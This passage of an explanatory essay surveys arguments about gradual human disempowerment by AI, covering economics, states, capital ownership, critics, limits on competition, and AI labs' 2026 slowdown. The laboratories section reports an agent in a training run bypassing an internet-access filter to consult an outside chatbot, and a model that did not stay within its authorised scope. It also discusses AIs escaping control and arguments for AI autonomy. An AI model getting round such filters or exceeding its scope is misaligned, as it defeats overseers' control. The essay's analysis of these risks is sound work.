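Whether a society of AIs would be like that is part of a broader question in the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2018 essay, *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* He separates two properties that are easily confused. An AI is a moral patient if it can suffer or flourish and we should care how we treat it. It is a good successor if we could be glad to see it shape the future according to its own preferences. A being that suffers might want to fill the universe with paperclips, while an AI that feels nothing might want to create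 a world full of happy creatures.

The experiments on cooperation don't settle either question, because a program can keep its promises to score points without feeling anything, and agents that treat each other fairly may want nothing worthwhile. Christiano thought that some unaligned AIs might still be good successors, for example if they had developed through a process much like human evolution. Millidge's argument makes that somewhat more plausible for AIs that had to live with equals. But that would do little for people alive at the time if those AIs cared only for one another.

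## What keeps an economy serving people when AI does the work

A firm pays its staff because it needs their work and they can leave, whether or not it cares about them. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that much of what economies, states and cultures do for people rests on needs like this one, and that AI could remove those needs. This could happen without any AI rebelling. People would hand over one task after another because machines did them better or more cheaply, and could end up with little influence over their civilisation.

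### Workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences

Most people earn money by working and spend it on things they want, which gives firms a reason to make those things. If machines bake the bread, the money that used to pay bakers goes to whoever owns the machines and supplies their electricity. Once this happens in most industries, firms will sell mainly to owners and to each other. The economy could then grow quickly while producing chips and power stations that do little for most people. Since a market in effect weights people's wishes by their wealth, those with neither wages nor property would no longer influence what gets made. Managers would lose influence too, because waiting for a person to approve each decision slows a firm down.

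States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them. Countries that educated people and gave them political power built better armies and more productive economies. A government that lived on taxes from AI firms would lose little revenue if its citizens went hungry or went on strike. Rulers who want to break up a protest also depend on police, who might refuse orders that machines might carry out.

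Governments funded mainly by oil are a partial precedent, and many of them are undemocratic. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can outlast the need that helped create them, at least for some decades.

Culture has also depended on people's work, though less obviously. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical review of the paper, accepts its point that cultures could only evolve in directions that kept people productive, and therefore alive. A custom that left everyone too ill to farm would have died out with its followers. If AI does the farming, such a custom could spread for as long as it held people's attention. AI systems would also write many of the songs and stories, and keep many people company.

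People normally use one of these systems to correct another. Workers who lose out in the market can vote for higher taxes on firms, and voters whom the government ignores can campaign or strike. Kulveit and colleagues worry that all these corrections would weaken at the same time. A trade union whose members have lost their jobs can't collect dues or strike. The government it appeals to may depend on AI firms for revenue and defence, and the public may hear about the dispute from AI assistants those firms built.

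### Owning instead of working

A hopeful reply separates labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. When parents hire a guard to watch the house while their children sleep, the guard does the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. The children can be safe even if their parents would be hopeless guards. People could likewise become useless as workers and still own the capital, while AIs earn money and defend property for them, much as many pensioners already live on the work of others.

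People might have plenty to live on after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever people can do. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* gives an example in which American billionaires give 1% of their wealth to people abroad. Their wealth would have to double 16 times before that 1% could provide the equivalent of $500,000 for every person on Earth. This would take only a few years if the economy doubled every few months. The essay therefore doesn't treat material hardship as the main risk.

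*Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) treats purchases as votes on what a fully automated economy should produce. Rich people get more votes, but giving everyone an equal basic income would correct this. The proposal depends on someone continuing to pay that income after the recipients are no longer economically useful, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that anyone reliably would.

Even if ownership keeps people in charge, most people may not be among them. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* discusses the economist Thomas Piketty's observation that the fortunes of the rich tend to grow faster, because the rich save more and can hire better money managers. From 1980 to 2010, for example, the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns. This advantage matters more as capital's share of income grows. The blog No Set Gauge, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *It's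 Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, describes the best case as a much richer, more unequal and very static Norway, where everyone lives well but someone born without capital has almost no chance of affecting the wider world.

### How owners lose control

Millidge was less hopeful that owning capital would protect people than he later was about cooperation among AIs. His May 2024 essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* compares people with the landowning aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Within one or two centuries, aristocrats had at most a minor role in the new economy, although they had seemed perfectly placed to own it. They had controlled most of the capital and the political system, and factories and railways needed huge investments.

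Part of the reason was that capital shifted from land to factories. Today's owners might also hold the wrong assets if future wealth comes from computing power or AI systems themselves. They could try to buy a share of everything, but the fastest growth tends to happen in new firms whose shares the public can't buy. Some of these firms hardly need outside investors because their early profits pay for their expansion.

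New firms also keep part of what they create, because owners of capital don't know the most each firm would pay for it. Suppose a landowner has three similar sites, and three factory builders would pay at most $100, $200 and $300 for one. If everyone must pay the same rent, the landowner does best by charging $200, which brings in $400 from two tenants. The builder who would have paid $300 keeps the other $100 to invest. Under feudalism, landowners knew roughly what each field would yield and could take nearly all of the surplus. They couldn't estimate this for factories, and people would find it even harder for businesses that AIs had invented.

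If the original owners lose 1% of their share of the economy in each round of investment, they have 37% of their original share left after 100 rounds and 5% after 300. But Millidge thinks newcomers take more than half of the new value. If the owners' share halves each time, less than 1% of it is left after seven rounds. Even before their share shrinks that far, people might lose control of the firms they own, because managers know far more than shareholders about what goes on inside. AI managers would also think faster and could coordinate better with each other.

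As with Southtown, people could get much richer while their share shrank, so Millidge doesn't predict poverty. He thinks a modern person with a country house probably lives better than a powerful lord did. But people would still have lost control of the long-term future.

Some readers of the essay disputed the history, since many heirs of European nobles are still rich. Others replied that this counts only the families that stayed rich. One of them cited estimates that 18th-century Europe had three or four million nobles, about 2% of its population, and doubted that a similar share lives off land today. The reply seems right about the nobility as a whole, but it doesn't show that people would lose their capital in the same way.

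The analogy is weakest where it treats AIs as independent people. Christiano explains in *Machine intelligence and capital* that the rich of one period don't own all of the next because people have always been the most important resource, and nobody can control what the next generation will want. A lord couldn't own an industrialist's talent, but someone might own an AI with the same talent. One commenter on Millidge's essay imagines aristocrats whose share of the capital was matched by an equal share of the industrialists and workers, all devoted to enriching them. Those aristocrats would probably have kept their dominant position. The case for ownership therefore depends on AIs serving their owners as capably as independent AIs serve themselves, which the strategy-stealing assumption also requires.

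A tax could return some of what people lose. If people lose 1% of their share each round, and a tax gives them 4% of the AIs' holdings, their share settles at 80%. If they lose half of their share each round, even a tax that gives them half of the AIs' holdings would leave them with only 50%. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on companies run by AIs, relies on such taxes to answer the worry about disempowerment, and adds that people will still be able to vote and to regulate AI. This is a good answer to a loss of income, but a weaker one to Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that votes may lose their force once a state no longer needs its voters.

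### Critics of the disempowerment thesis

A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* expects the same pressures to concentrate power in some people, or in AIs that disobey, and thinks this is more likely than everyone losing power. The commenter thinks developers will probably be able to stop AIs from telling flagrant lies or falsifying measurements. Shareholders, board members and officials could then ask honest AI advisers whether they were losing control of a firm, and take the firm to court if they were.

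Kulveit and colleagues answer that institutions build and use AI more than individuals do, and that institutions serve people less faithfully than they seem to. An insurer's AI might do exactly what the claims department wants and reject as many valid claims as it can. Honest advice would help the insurer's shareholders, but they may be happy with the result. The commenter's argument works best for people who already have power, which is consistent with the prediction that power will become concentrated.

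Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition, and that they include feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause protests or political conflict long before anyone builds it. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

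This makes a smooth decline less likely, but opposition has a better chance while firms still need people than after machines have taken over their work. Strikes and mass refusals have worked because someone needed the people taking part.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an existential threat. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* calls gradual disempowerment a problem but not an existential threat by itself, and cites Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger as holding a similar view. The commenter admits that this is true only in a technical sense. In that sense, humanity's potential would count as fulfilled even if one billionaire took over the Earth and killed nearly everyone outside his own ideological camp, as long as the AIs still took his orders.

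### Agreements, limits and a Gardener

Agreements among rivals suit negative-sum competition. They concentrate little power because each party stays in charge of its own affairs, but they can't restrain anyone who prefers to keep competing.

Limits on competition can restrain unwilling rivals too. Millidge proposes to prevent populations of AIs that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially, and to leave long-term planning to humans. Firms could still use AI agents for limited tasks. In 2024 he thought there was little money in more independent agents. A commenter disagreed, because an employer will pay more for someone who can work towards a distant goal than for someone who needs new instructions every hour. If the commenter is right, firms would forgo more money by keeping the limits as agents improved. Millidge cites nuclear power and genetic engineering to show that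 regulation can hold back a whole field. He considers the reasons for restricting them much weaker than the reasons for restricting AI, so they also illustrate the risk of holding back useful technology on weak grounds. Limits can also protect established firms from newcomers, as the rules of medieval guilds did.

A singleton, a single decision-maker with no serious rival, could end external competition. Bostrom stresses that it could be a democratic world government rather than a dictator. In "Meditations on Moloch", Alexander hopes for a "Gardener", a superintelligent AI that would protect human values everywhere from being competed away. The Gardener would need the right values from the beginning, because nothing else would be strong enough to correct it. A badly run singleton could stagnate or become a tyranny and stay that way, because it would face no rivals like those that take customers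 from a badly run firm. It would also have to spend resources on preventing competition among its own parts.

Millidge doesn't expect his limits to last forever. He thinks some capable AIs will eventually escape human control, and that a strong population of obedient AIs will have to keep them from gaining much power. He wants to gain time until people can upload themselves and merge with AI systems, so that they no longer have to compete as biological humans.

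### The laboratories in 2026

The main AI companies spent much of 2026 discussing the first two remedies. In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. That condition frees it from pausing when the race is close, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

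In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, disagreed about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather have a plan than panic in a crisis.

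Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He noted that the AI companies, unlike the drivers, had no formal agreement. The White House planned to vet the most advanced models before release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a standards body to test them.

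*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, Amodei saw little sense in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently on their own or deceive people on a large scale. He now thought an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed giving independent evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to do the same.

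Such inspectors could make an agreement much easier to keep. Suppose two laboratories have the same payoffs as the two shops, and after each round there is an 80% chance that the race continues. If both keep to a slower pace, each can expect 15 in total. A laboratory that secretly speeds up gets 5 a round until inspectors catch it, then 1 a round after the other speeds up too. If inspectors have a 10% chance of catching it each round, it can expect about 19, which is more than it would get by keeping the agreement. If they have a 25% chance, it can expect only 15 and gains nothing by cheating.

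OpenAI then stopped some of its work without waiting for an agreement. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had bypassed a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

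These decisions show that competition left OpenAI some slack. But its own models were misbehaving and could have damaged it directly, so the decisions are weaker evidence of whether it would make a sacrifice for everyone else. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* doubts that commercial rivals will hold back for long. It compares them with Boeing, which was under pressure to catch up with Airbus and hid the limitations of its 737 Max. Anthropic and OpenAI were hoping to raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars on the stock market, and President Trump had rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China.

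The events of 2026 support Jedlička's view that people don't simply watch as the technology advances. They have less to do with the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe, because the laboratories were worried about agents that broke out of their restrictions, and an AI that stays within its restrictions can still replace a worker or a soldier. A slower pace would give governments more time to arrange taxes and a basic income, but it wouldn't make firms need workers again.

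### Whether human values should be preserved

All these remedies assume that people should try to keep the future in line with human values. Hanson accepts that competition will keep changing values, as it has in the past. A medieval landowner would have disliked much of what people now care about, and few of us wish he could have prevented it. The philosopher Nick Land would side with the process of competition. He believes capitalism already tends towards systems that pursue power and growth for their own sake.

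*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses Millidge's comparison with the aristocracy to describe people and AIs sharing power peacefully. A commenter on Millidge's essay similarly argues that sophisticated AIs could deserve a say in the future, just as our children do. Many aristocrats gained individually from industrialisation, and some came to value the welfare of others above the dominance of their own class.

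Another commenter called this "advance capitulation to whoever takes over" and jokingly asked for all of the first commenter's belongings, since a suitable change of values would make the loss welcome. This is a good objection to Land, but not to the claim that AIs might deserve moral concern, which depends on what they are like. If winning were a reason to adopt the winner's values, people would have the same reason to adopt any values they expected to win. Whoever takes over is usually glad to have done so, but that is not evidence about whether others should be glad.

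Human values also came from a contest that our ancestors won, so their origin doesn't justify them either. But people can examine their values and change them for a reason, for example when they learn that animals they had treated as objects feel pain. Selection can replace values without anyone having a reason to change them, as when defectors take over in the prisoner's dilemma even though nobody has shown the cooperators that they were wrong.
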